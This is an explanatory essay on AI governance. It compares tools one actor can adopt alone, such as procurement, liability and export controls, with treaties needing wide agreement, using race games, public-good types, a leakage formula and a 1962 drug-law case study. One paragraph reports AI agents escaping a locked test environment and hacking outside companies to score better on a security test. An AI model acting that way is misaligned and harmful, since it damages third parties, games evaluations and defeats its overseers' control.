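# AI governance tools that one actor can use alone, and tools that need others to agree

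## Why it matters how many parties must agree

AI governance is the set of laws, contracts, company policies and international agreements that people use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. One party can use some of these measures alone. For example, a court can order a company to pay for damage without consulting courts abroad, and a government can refuse to buy software that fails a safety test. Other measures need many parties to agree, such as a treaty that limits how fast AI may advance, which does little until the countries able to build the most advanced systems sign it and comply.

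A unilateral tool is a measure that one company, buyer or government can adopt without anyone else's consent. Such tools are comparatively quick to put in place, but people who work on AI policy disagree about how much danger this removes if competitors don't change what they do. The answer affects what a legislature, purchasing office or company board should do first.

### The models, their makers and the harms

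Most of the argument concerns general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform many kinds of task. Training software adjusts a very large set of numbers inside a model, called weights, until the model captures the patterns in a huge body of text, images or other data. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. "Compute" means computing power, and engineers measure training compute, the amount used to make a model, in arithmetic operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to the report's estimate as relayed by the legal blog Inside Privacy. The report also estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so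 few organisations try.

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near that level. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. But China has more contenders. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones.

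Several of the Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models from any country have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. If a safety rule covers only the leading companies, similar capabilities may therefore be available in models outside the rule within a few months.

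Bengio and colleagues sort the harms into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use, or misuse, is when a person uses a model to do damage, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary accidents, where a system gives false information or fails at its task, and loss of control, where a system acts in ways that the people responsible for it did not intend and cannot readily stop. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from the widespread use of AI, and policymakers mostly need other tools to address them.

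A mild loss of control has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score better on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe.

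### The main tools

Six kinds of measure come up again and again in proposals to prevent these harms.

- Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm that one's conduct or product has caused. Courts apply it after the fact. It changes behaviour beforehand only if a company expects to lose in court and to have the money to pay.
- Insurance is a contract in which a company pays regular premiums and the insurer covers specified losses. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, count it as a form of governance because insurers have a reason to measure risk. Insurers against cyberattack, for example, lower premiums for customers with good security and turn some careless ones away.
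- Procurement is purchasing by governments and other large organisations, which can write safety conditions into the contract.
- Market rules are the conditions that a jurisdiction sets for selling within its borders. Their force comes from market access, the permission to sell there, which companies will go to some trouble to keep.
- Export controls are bans or licence requirements that a government places on selling particular goods abroad. In AI they mainly cover the advanced chips that training requires.
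- A treaty is a binding agreement between states. A safety treaty usually also needs verification, which means checking by inspection, records or technical means that each party is keeping its promise.

Companies also make pledges of their own, alone or jointly with rivals.

### Why caution alone can lose

Suppose two firms, A and B, are close competitors, and each could spend several extra months testing its next model. Both would be better off if both tested, because a disaster would ruin whichever firm caused it. But if A tests and B does not, B releases first and takes the customers. If B does test, A can gain by skipping the tests and releasing first. So each firm, reasoning separately, skips them. Economists and political scientists call this a collective action problem, in which the members of a group all prefer one outcome but their individual incentives lead them to another.

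In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe in every round, without knowing which round will be the last. Two safe companies earn 1 point each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2. When the choices differ, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. According to the rules in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the company with more progress at the end wins 100 points, and tied companies split the prize. Unsafe choices also build up a risk of disaster, which can make a company lose everything if it finishes first or tied.

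Over a race of average length, two companies that always play safe finish with 59 points each. Two that never do finish with 68 each, multiplied by the chance that disaster does not strike. The other two outcomes follow from the same rules, since an unsafe firm facing a safe one finishes ahead and takes the whole prize. If constant unsafe play carries a 30% risk of disaster, firm A can expect roughly the following totals:

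| | B always safe | B always unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A always safe | 59 | 5 |
| A always unsafe | 85 | 48 |

A scores more by being unsafe, whether B is safe (85 against 59) or unsafe (48 against 5). The same holds for B, so both end up with 48 when they could have had 59 by both being safe. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

This result depends heavily on the 30% risk. If the risk is below about 13%, two unsafe firms do better than two safe ones, so neither has a selfish reason to want an agreement, even if the public would want one. If it is above about 51%, a firm no longer gains by cheating on a safe rival, and each prefers caution if it expects caution from the other. This is called a stag hunt. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts how the political scientist Robert Jervis used both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt to explain why states arm against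 each other. Firms in a prisoner's dilemma need something that punishes cheating, whereas firms in a stag hunt may need only good evidence of what the other side is doing.

The game leaves out the fact that a disaster at one AI company could hurt the others too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that a single developer's carelessness could devastate the entire industry, and uses the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident as its model of an event that destroys public trust. A risk whose size depends mainly on the least careful party is called a weakest-link risk. It invites free riding, because each firm benefits from the others' spending on safety and would rather not pay for its own.

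Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this shared danger mathematically in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to top speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the better of their AI models is ahead of safety research, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that chance is low, both firms race. When it is high, mutual restraint is stable and all-out racing is not, even without a regulator or contract. In between, either pattern can be stable, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other.

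So competition does not always prevent restraint. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits, and they may race even when the risk is far higher than the public would accept. Secrecy also makes restraint harder. A firm that can hide its newest capabilities before releasing them can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, and the longer it can hide them, the more tempting this becomes. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

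### The cost of waiting for everyone

A government persuaded by the two-firm example might decide to do nothing until its rivals agree, which may take years or never happen. Ahead of talks between the United States and China in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both sides to discuss slowing AI development but warned against expecting a treaty from the meeting. In a June 2026 post quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic said a meaningful pause would require agreement among "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". The company expected to slow down if the others verifiably did. If every party makes a conditional commitment like this one before anyone can verify what the others are doing, no one will slow down.

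Meanwhile, legislatures can adopt cheaper measures on their own. The laws that California and New York have considered, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, centre on publishing safety policies, protecting whistleblowers, testing models for dangerous abilities and reporting bad results to the government. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of such rules at about 1% of the cost of training a model. If a legislature waited for China to adopt the same rules, it would lose years of testing and reporting to save its companies that 1%.

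Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed. Waiting for other parties to agree can also leave people exposed, but a government that adopts a measure alone can undo it alone. For example, a 2023 US executive order required companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the government, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the requirement disappeared after the change of administration.

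### Two camps

Some people argue that unilateral steps mostly hand the lead to whoever is less careful. Their reasoning follows the table above, with companies or countries in place of A and B. If the cautious party drops back, they argue, the risky work continues elsewhere (an effect called leakage), and the cautious party has less influence over it. Axios reported in July 2026 that American companies and policymakers feared ceding the frontier to China. More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers had just described, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), intense pressure on companies and countries "not to unilaterally slow". OpenAI made a different objection in June 2026, saying that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

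A related argument is that steps taken alone gain too little time. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is far shorter than that. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to training its next model would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland also estimated that a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a new, stronger model to help build its successor would put off the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from a speculative forecasting model, and Lifland calls the uncertainty high. Lifland still wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it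 is serious, and then negotiate.

The other camp holds that unilateral steps are faster than agreement and often nearly as effective. Part of its case is that safety rules would reduce the US lead over China only slightly. Astral Codex Ten, a blog, starts from a US advantage of about ten to one in computing power, as of roughly late 2025, and supposes that safety rules add 1–2% to the cost of training, which would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 to one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a similar imbalance between companies: in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. This argument is a strong reply to people who oppose disclosure and testing rules because of China. It does not cover a long pause, and Astral Codex Ten notes that most advocates of a pause want a mutual one.

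A bolder argument holds that one country could also slow AI development by acting alone. According to *America First*, an essay from the summer of 2026, Chinese companies may make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models, known as distillation. If so, slowing American progress would slow Chinese progress too, without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation, and that Chinese teams have also invented techniques that American companies now use.

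Amodei adds a third mechanism, imitation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He reports that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account of his own company. He also concedes that a company has more influence on other companies when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field.

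The camps are partly talking about different measures. Someone can consistently believe that a testing requirement is a very small burden and that a lone two-year pause would help a rival. The camps do disagree about slowing down, and much of that disagreement depends on how far ahead the United States is. Estimates vary widely. Amodei wrote in November 2026, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese companies may face a gap of up to nine months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, down from 12–14. It also disputes that the race has a finish line, since competitors can and will replicate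 whatever the leader builds. This weakens both camps' arguments, because a short lead leaves little room to slow down alone, but losing a lead matters less if it confers no lasting advantage.

The second disagreement is about how far Chinese progress depends on American models. *America First* calls for measuring what share of each new non-American model's ability comes from the public capabilities of American models. A high share would favour acting alone, while a low share would leave firm A roughly in its position in the table.

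## How to sort a proposal by whose agreement it needs

The two camps often have different measures in mind, so it helps to sort the measures before weighing the arguments. Every proposal can be sorted by who must consent before it can come into force (its agreement to adopt) and by who must go along before it reduces the risk in question (its agreement to work). For example, a government can ban something on its own authority, but the ban may do little until several other governments copy it.

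### Five steps and five levels

The sorting goes in this order:

1. Name the risk, as narrowly as possible. Faulty software in one country's hospitals and a model escaping from any laboratory in the world are both AI risks, but few tools do much about both.
2. List who must consent to adopt the tool, such as a company board, a legislature or a treaty's signatories.
3. List who must go along for the tool to work. This means the people whose conduct creates the risk, the governments with authority over them, and any suppliers the tool depends on.
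4. Ask whether outsiders can undo it, for example by selling a banned product or by publishing a model like the one a careful company withheld. Anyone who can do this belongs on the list from step 3.
5. Place the proposal on the agreement scale twice, once to adopt and once to work.

The agreement scale has five levels:

- Level 1: one private actor or public buyer, such as a developer or a city government.
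- Level 2: one government.
- Level 3: a few allied governments, or all the leading firms in one country.
- Level 4: rival great powers, which in AI means mainly the United States and China.
- Level 5: nearly all states.

Higher levels are usually harder to reach. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), explains why two countries can often enforce an agreement more easily than a large group can. If one cheats, the other can retaliate by abandoning its own side of the deal, and has good reason to. In a large group, members who retaliate may mostly hurt themselves, so the threat isn't credible. Other countries went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol after the United States declined to ratify it. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore be easier to enforce than one among 150 states.

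Chatham House, a London research institute, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the United States and China for now. The United States sees no reason to constrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes.

### Why the two scores differ

US export controls on AI chips show how much the scores can differ. The risk considered here is that Chinese developers get enough advanced chips to train frontier models. Adopting the controls is level 2 because it required only the US government, which introduced them in October 2022 and tightened them a year later.

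For the controls to work, Chinese factories must also be unable to make equivalent chips. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuits. Only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes these machines, so the Dutch government must cooperate. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe such machines as a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers make and everyone in the industry needs. Outsiders can also undo the controls by reselling chips through third countries or renting out computing power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls include no way to check where a chip goes after its sale. The score to work is level 3 because most of the suppliers who matter are in allied countries.

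This score could get worse if advanced chipmaking spreads, because more governments would have to agree. Ansari estimates that the leverage from concentrated manufacturing could erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and about 2036 on optimistic ones.

The score also depends on the risk named in step 1. A hospital that refuses to buy untested diagnostic software protects its own patients whatever other hospitals do, so against the risk to those patients the policy scores 1 to adopt and 1 to work. Against the risk that a developer loses control of a frontier model, the policy still scores 1 to adopt but would need something like level 4 to work, because one hospital's purchases barely affect how anyone trains models.

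### How contributions add up

The third step is usually the hardest, because it isn't obvious how many parties have to take part. Economists' concept of a public good is useful here. Everyone can benefit from a public good whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, suggest that AI safety may be one, which would explain why developers free ride on each other's precautions.

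In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that the amount of a public good that a community enjoys is not always the sum of what its members contribute. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the possibilities with a city's defences:

- Total effort: the strength of a single wall depends on the combined work of all the builders.
- Weakest link: an enemy attacks the wall at its lowest point, so only the lowest section matters.
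- Best shot: the city has several walls, one behind another, and only the highest matters.

Suppose three builders contribute 2, 5 and 9 units. The city's protection is 16 under total effort, 2 under weakest link and 9 under best shot. If the builder who contributed 2 adds one more unit, protection rises to 17 under total effort and to 3 under weakest link, but stays at 9 under best shot.

Varian then asks what selfish parties would do. Party *i* chooses an effort *x* at a cost of *c* per unit, and gains *v* if the system holds. The system holds with probability *P(F)*, where *F* is the combined effort, so the party's expected payoff is *P(F)v − cx*. Under total effort or best shot, the party with the highest ratio of *v* to *c* does all the work and the others free ride. Under weakest link, effort above the lowest contribution is wasted, so the party with the lowest ratio sets the level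 for everyone. Adding parties with differing costs makes a total-effort system more reliable, because one of them is likely to have a low cost, but makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because one of them is likely to have a high cost.

The effect of going first also depends on the type of system. When a leader acts visibly in a weakest-link system, the others match its effort up to their own limits, and the group reaches the best outcome that self-interested behavior allows. In a total-effort system, each follower reduces its own effort by the amount the leader contributes. A company that hopes others will follow its example needs to know which type of system it is in.

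Weakest-link systems discourage free riding because a party that shirks immediately lowers its own protection. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people play all three versions in turn-based experiments. The results strongly supported the theory that free riding is least for weakest-link goods and greatest for best-shot goods.

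Barrett applies the three types to cooperation between countries. Cutting greenhouse gases is a total-effort problem, and a treaty can help. Knowledge of how to make a polio vaccine is a best-shot good, and the United States stood to gain enough from it to justify paying the whole cost alone. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because one country that fails to eliminate it ruins the effort for all. Barrett thinks a treaty may be the wrong tool for eradication, since it binds only the states that join. Smallpox eradication relied instead on coordination and on money for poor countries that could not have eliminated the disease on their own.

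Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had a strong reason to eliminate it too, because it could then stop vaccinating. By contrast, the last careless AI developer has an incentive to stay careless, because its rivals' caution leaves it more of the market.

Barrett's later book, *Why Cooperate?*, adds two more types: mutual restraint, where states agree on what not to do, and coordination, where they agree on a common standard. AI Impacts (2016), a research group, gives nuclear non-proliferation as an example of mutual restraint. It is hard to achieve because many countries have strong reasons of their own to keep nuclear weapons. Deflecting an asteroid is much easier because a single country would find it worthwhile to do it alone, according to *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* in Resources.

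These categories don't determine exactly how many participants a proposal needs. In a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) notes that the world can limit climate change without Monaco or Montenegro, because their emissions are too small to matter. Similarly, the agreement of a state with no AI developers and few chips matters only if it can host developers or chips from elsewhere.

### Where AI risks fit

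Some cases are fairly easy to sort. Ordinary accidents with AI products are mostly local, so one government's rules can deal with many of them. Misuse of openly published models is close to a weakest-link risk, because one company that publishes dangerous weights exposes everybody and cannot recall them. Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in the same category, and observes that countries therefore tend to spend too little on preventing attacks and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Slowing AI development is a case of mutual restraint.

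Safety research looks like a best-shot good, since one laboratory's discovery could help everyone. But Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety work also makes models more capable, and some needs highly capable models. A laboratory or government that fears spreading dangerous abilities may keep such results to itself. Even a published method protects people only where developers use it.

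Loss of control is the most disputed case, and there are at least three positions:

- It is a weakest-link risk if one escaped system could do worldwide damage.
- It is closer to a total-effort risk if several developers each add a similar chance of disaster. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot cases as extremes, with "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods in between, and AI may well belong somewhere in that middle range.
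- It is a best-shot problem if the first developer to build a very powerful system gains a lasting lead and can stop others from building dangerous ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss a version of this, in which a single international body stays so far ahead that nobody tries to compete. If Asia Society is right that rivals will replicate whatever the leader builds, the approach fails.

Blomquist and colleagues write that a great power may gain enough from safety to provide some of it alone, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve its own interests. But uncoordinated decisions by great powers can speed up the AI race.

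### How much leakage takes away

Step 4 asks about outsiders, and a simple formula shows how much they matter. Suppose a rule covers a share *s* of the world's risky activity and cuts the risk there by a fraction *r*. A fraction *d* of the covered activity then moves to places the rule does not reach. Barrett describes the same shift in pollution control, where countries that cut emissions raise their own industry's costs and production moves abroad.

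If the total risk before the rule is 1, the risk afterwards has three parts. Activity the rule never covered still contributes 1 − *s*, activity that moved still contributes *sd*, and activity that stayed contributes *s*(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*). These add up to 1 − *s*(1 − *d*)*r*, so the rule has removed *s*(1 − *d*)*r* of the total.

If a rule covers 70% of the activity, halves the risk there and drives 20% of it away, it removes 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 28%. Some variations are instructive:

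- A stricter rule that cuts the risk by 80% but drives away 60% of the activity removes only 22%, less than the milder rule.
- If more governments adopt the milder rule, so that it covers 90% of the activity and only 5% escapes, it removes 43%.
- If the activity that moves becomes three times as dangerous as before, because its new hosts are careless, the original rule removes nothing at all.

The formula leaves out imitation, which would help the rule. It also treats every unit of activity as equally risky, which poorly describes a field where a few companies do the most advanced work.

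### Five developers

Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. If the catastrophes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Suppose also that a careful developer cuts its own chance to 0.5%. The table shows the overall risk as more developers become careful. Its last column instead assumes that any catastrophe would come from one common cause, such as a flaw in a training method they all use, so the overall risk equals that of the least careful developer.

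| Careful firms | Overall risk, independent disasters | Overall risk, one common cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.6% | 2% |
| One | 8.2% | 2% |
| Two | 6.8% | 2% |
| Three | 5.4% | 2% |
| Four | 3.9% | 2% |
| Five | 2.5% | 0.5% |

If disasters are independent, each careful firm lowers the risk by about 1.4 percentage points, whatever the others do, which is close to a total-effort problem. If they share one common cause, the risk doesn't fall until all five firms are careful, which is a pure weakest-link problem. Much of the dispute about loss of control therefore depends on how similar the developers' mistakes would be. Companies that copy each other's techniques probably make related mistakes, which would put the actual risk somewhere between the two columns.

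When firms differ in how careful they are, the overall risk also depends more on the least careful one, as in a weakest-link problem. If one of the five has a 20% chance of disaster and the others 2% each, the overall risk is 26%. More care by the other four lowers that only to 22%. Cutting the riskiest firm's chance to 2%, with no change by the others, lowers it to 9.6%.

The calculation also assumes that nobody changes speed in response. Suppose one firm becomes careful and slows down, and the other four hurry to take its place, raising their risk from 2% to 2.5% each. The overall risk is then 10.1%, slightly worse than if nobody had been careful. A cautious firm might instead relieve the pressure on its rivals.

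Models of competition disagree about which response is more likely. Fudenberg and Koh found that mutual restraint can be stable when the danger is high. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build human-level AI. In that model, the danger appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy, so a bigger danger slows nobody. Anyone using figures like those in the table should at least check what happens if rivals speed up.

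### Other people's sorting schemes

Amodei proposed three steps in September 2026. In the first, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own and asked governments to require it of other companies. In the second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some forms of this are legally challenging and need government support. In the third, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in order.

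On the agreement scale, adopting these steps takes roughly levels 1, 3 and 4. The scale has no separate score for how much agreement a step needs in order to work, and outside evaluators show why one would be useful. A single company can invite evaluators in and learn about its own faults, so the step is level 1 both to adopt and to work. But Amodei also calls evaluators the key to verifying any commitment about pace. For that purpose, rivals have to admit evaluators too, including rivals in China if the commitment is global.

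Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts by setting, rating 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips under four scenarios: domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a treaty with its own verification body, and industry self-regulation. Domestic regulators can use existing tools, such as cloud companies' billing records. Self-regulation is the most limited, because voluntary action cannot easily change hardware or coordinate several firms. A treaty would rely on the least developed technology. Ansari recommends building domestic rules first, then bilateral ones, then a treaty, because waiting for an ideal treaty would leave a dangerous gap.

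Ansari's two-state category covers both a deal between the United States and an ally (level 3 on the agreement scale) and a deal between the United States and China (level 4). Ansari also puts export controls in this category, while acknowledging that the current US controls are a unilateral version. The category therefore doesn't separate whose agreement is needed to adopt a tool from whose agreement is needed for it to work.

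A companion paper, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), covers controls on running models rather than training them. It merges bilateral and multilateral agreements into one scenario because both let countries share certification bodies. This loses the distinction between allies and rivals. But the paper adds a scenario for cloud providers and model marketplaces, private companies that can enforce rules on many customers at once. It also separates four parties who might defeat a control: the developer, the company running the model, the user, and someone who retrains the model afterwards. That list is a good checklist for step 4. None of the paper's 20 controls proved adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

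Emery-Xu and colleagues sort rules by who enforces them (private bodies, national governments or international ones) and by the stage at which they apply (development, spread or use). Because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, far fewer parties can build an advanced model than can use one. A rule on training therefore needs fewer parties to agree than a rule on use.

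*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives three reasons to prefer international agreements to domestic rules. The chip supply chain is global, so verification needs cooperation; harms cross borders; and competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. These are reasons to seek an agreement, but they don't show that a government has to wait for others before adopting any measures of its own.

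### Sixteen proposals scored

Several proposals in the table below come from published plans. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes domestic rules, including reports on data-centre use, alongside an international agency, a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips and a US-led partnership of allies. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests a shared definition of serious AI incidents and a reporting window of about 72 hours. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting progress towards AI far beyond human ability. It warns that letting owners volunteer their chips for monitoring would be politically easier but would probably not give enough assurance.

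The scores are judgments, and each applies only to the risk named beside it. The "to work" score is the lowest level at which a tool would achieve at least half of what it would achieve if everyone took part. In the leakage example, the tool achieves *s*(1 − *d*), or 56%, of its full effect, which is just above that threshold. Three careful firms out of five achieve about 59% of the full reduction if disasters are independent and nobody speeds up. With ten firms at the frontier, three careful ones would achieve under a third, so the score for shared standards depends partly on how many Chinese developers count as frontier firms.

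| Proposal | Risk | To adopt | To work | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety conditions in one buyer's contracts | Failures in systems it buys | 1 | 1 | The buyer can refuse a bad product whatever others do |
| Outside evaluators in one company | Unnoticed faults in its models | 1 | 1 | The evaluators need access to only one firm |
| Publishing a new safety method | Nobody knows how to fix a fault | 1 | 1 | One discovery is enough, if others can use it |
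| One company keeps its weights private | Misuse of models that capable | 1 | 4 | Chinese firms publish similar models within months |
| One company pauses training | Loss of control anywhere | 1 | 4 | American and Chinese rivals would continue |
| Liability or compulsory insurance | Harm to people in one country | 2 | 2 | Courts and regulators can reach firms with money or customers there |
| Safety tests for sale in one large market | Unsafe products in that market | 2 | 2 | Firms that want the customers must comply |
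| Reports on data-centre use | Undeclared training in one country | 2 | 2 | The government has authority over the sites |
| Identity checks by cloud companies | Criminals renting computing power | 2 | 3 | A customer who fails a check can try a provider abroad |
| Chip export controls | A rival trains frontier models | 2 | 3 | Allied countries make essential equipment |
| Shared standards among leading US firms | Careless training at the frontier | 3 | 3 | They make up much of the frontier, unless rivals speed up |
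| Limits on pace among democracies | Progress outrunning safety research | 3 | 4 | Chinese developers are less than a year or so behind |
| US–China incident reporting | Each side misses the other's warning signs | 4 | 4 | Each government knows most about its own developers |
| US–China limit on training | Dangerous new abilities | 4 | 4 | The two countries host nearly all the leading developers |
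| Global halt before superintelligence | Loss of control over such a system | 4 | 5 | Hidden chips in any country could defeat it |
| Non-proliferation treaty for chips | Unmonitored training in third countries | 5 | 5 | Any state outside the treaty could host the chips |

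## How to judge whether a past rule changed an industry

The scores in the table are predictions, and one way to check them is to see what similar rules did to other dangerous technologies. People who argue about AI already make this comparison with boilers, nuclear plants, oil tankers, cars and ozone-depleting chemicals. But an industry can become safer for other reasons after a rule is introduced, so it helps to ask the same five questions about every case.

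### The five questions

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
| --- | --- |
| Did practice change? | Dated records of what firms did before and after the rule |
| Did the rule cause the change? | A similar group or country that did not have the rule |
| Did harm fall? | Counts of accidents, injuries or people exposed |
| Did activity move elsewhere? | Trade figures, and where firms test, produce and launch |
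| Did others copy the rule? | Later laws abroad, and signs that their drafters borrowed from it |

A rule can do well on one question and badly on another because firms may change how they work without making anyone safer. Relocation data also give an estimate of *d* in the leakage formula, and later laws abroad show imitation that the formula leaves out.

One common mistake is to credit a rule with a trend that was already under way. If accidents had been falling by 5% a year for a decade and kept falling at that rate, they would drop by another 40% over the next decade even if a new law did nothing.

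Another mistake is to study only famous successes. The US Congress passed steamboat safety laws in 1838, 1852 and 1871. The 1838 law had vague standards and relied on inspectors appointed by local judges, and boilers kept exploding. Anyone who looked only at the 1871 law, which created a national inspection service, would miss 33 years of weaker attempts.

Compliance on paper also doesn't always mean that companies changed what they do. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes a US government scheme for sharing information about cyber threats. Many businesses signed up, but a 2020 inspector general's report found that few had shared anything useful.

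The hardest mistake to avoid is crediting a rule with changes caused by the disaster that led to it. A disaster frightens customers and companies as well as legislators, so firms might have become more careful without any new law. This problem complicates the best-studied case, the US drug law of 1962.

### A worked example: the 1962 drug amendments

In 1937 an untested medicine killed over 100 Americans. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. An application took effect after 60 days unless the agency intervened.

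Thalidomide, a German sedative, went on sale in 1956 and soon reached over 40 countries. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By late 1961, health officials abroad had linked it to severe limb deformities in babies, and there were eventually thousands of cases. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the agency, had refused to approve the drug because the company seeking approval had too little clinical evidence. The company gave it to nearly 20,000 American patients anyway, and the agency identified 17 US cases.

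In October 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required companies to show through controlled trials that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe. The amendments also gave the FDA control over testing on people and ended automatic approval. But the 1938 law had already kept thalidomide off the US market, so the benefit of the new law must come from its effect on other drugs.

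#### Practice changed quickly

The average approval time was seven months until 1961, then rose to 14 months in 1964 and 27 months from 1967. The FDA says many companies set up rigorous research programmes, including controlled trials, for the first time.

Far fewer new drugs reached the market after 1962. The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known figures in 1973. From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities a year, meaning drugs based on a compound nobody had sold before. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16. Other new products, such as new combinations of existing drugs, fell from 298 a year to 94.

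#### How much of the fall did the law cause?

Peltzman built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from demand, such as the number of prescriptions. He fitted it to data from 1948 to 1962, then used it to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared in later years without the amendments. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an essay by critics of the agency, puts the estimate at about 41 a year and argues that the model deserves some trust because it tracked the earlier years well. Peltzman attributed the entire gap between the estimated and actual numbers to the amendments.

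Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), object that the model ignores everything that affects the supply of new drugs. They list four rival explanations:

- The decline was an illusion, because only unimportant drugs had disappeared. This was the FDA's first reply.
- Researchers had used up the easier discoveries during the boom of the 1950s.
- Thalidomide itself made doctors and companies cautious. The economist Stanley Lebergott said that the number of adventurous drugs would have fallen "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".
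- Safety tests had become more sophisticated and expensive, and companies would have adopted them anyway to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity.

The illusion theory fits the data poorly, because new drugs' share of total drug sales fell about as steeply as their number, from 20% to 5.5%. The effects of the other explanations are harder to separate from the effect of the law. An earlier study by Martin Baily used the number of recent drug launches as a sign that research opportunities were running out, but the effect he found disappeared when Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data.

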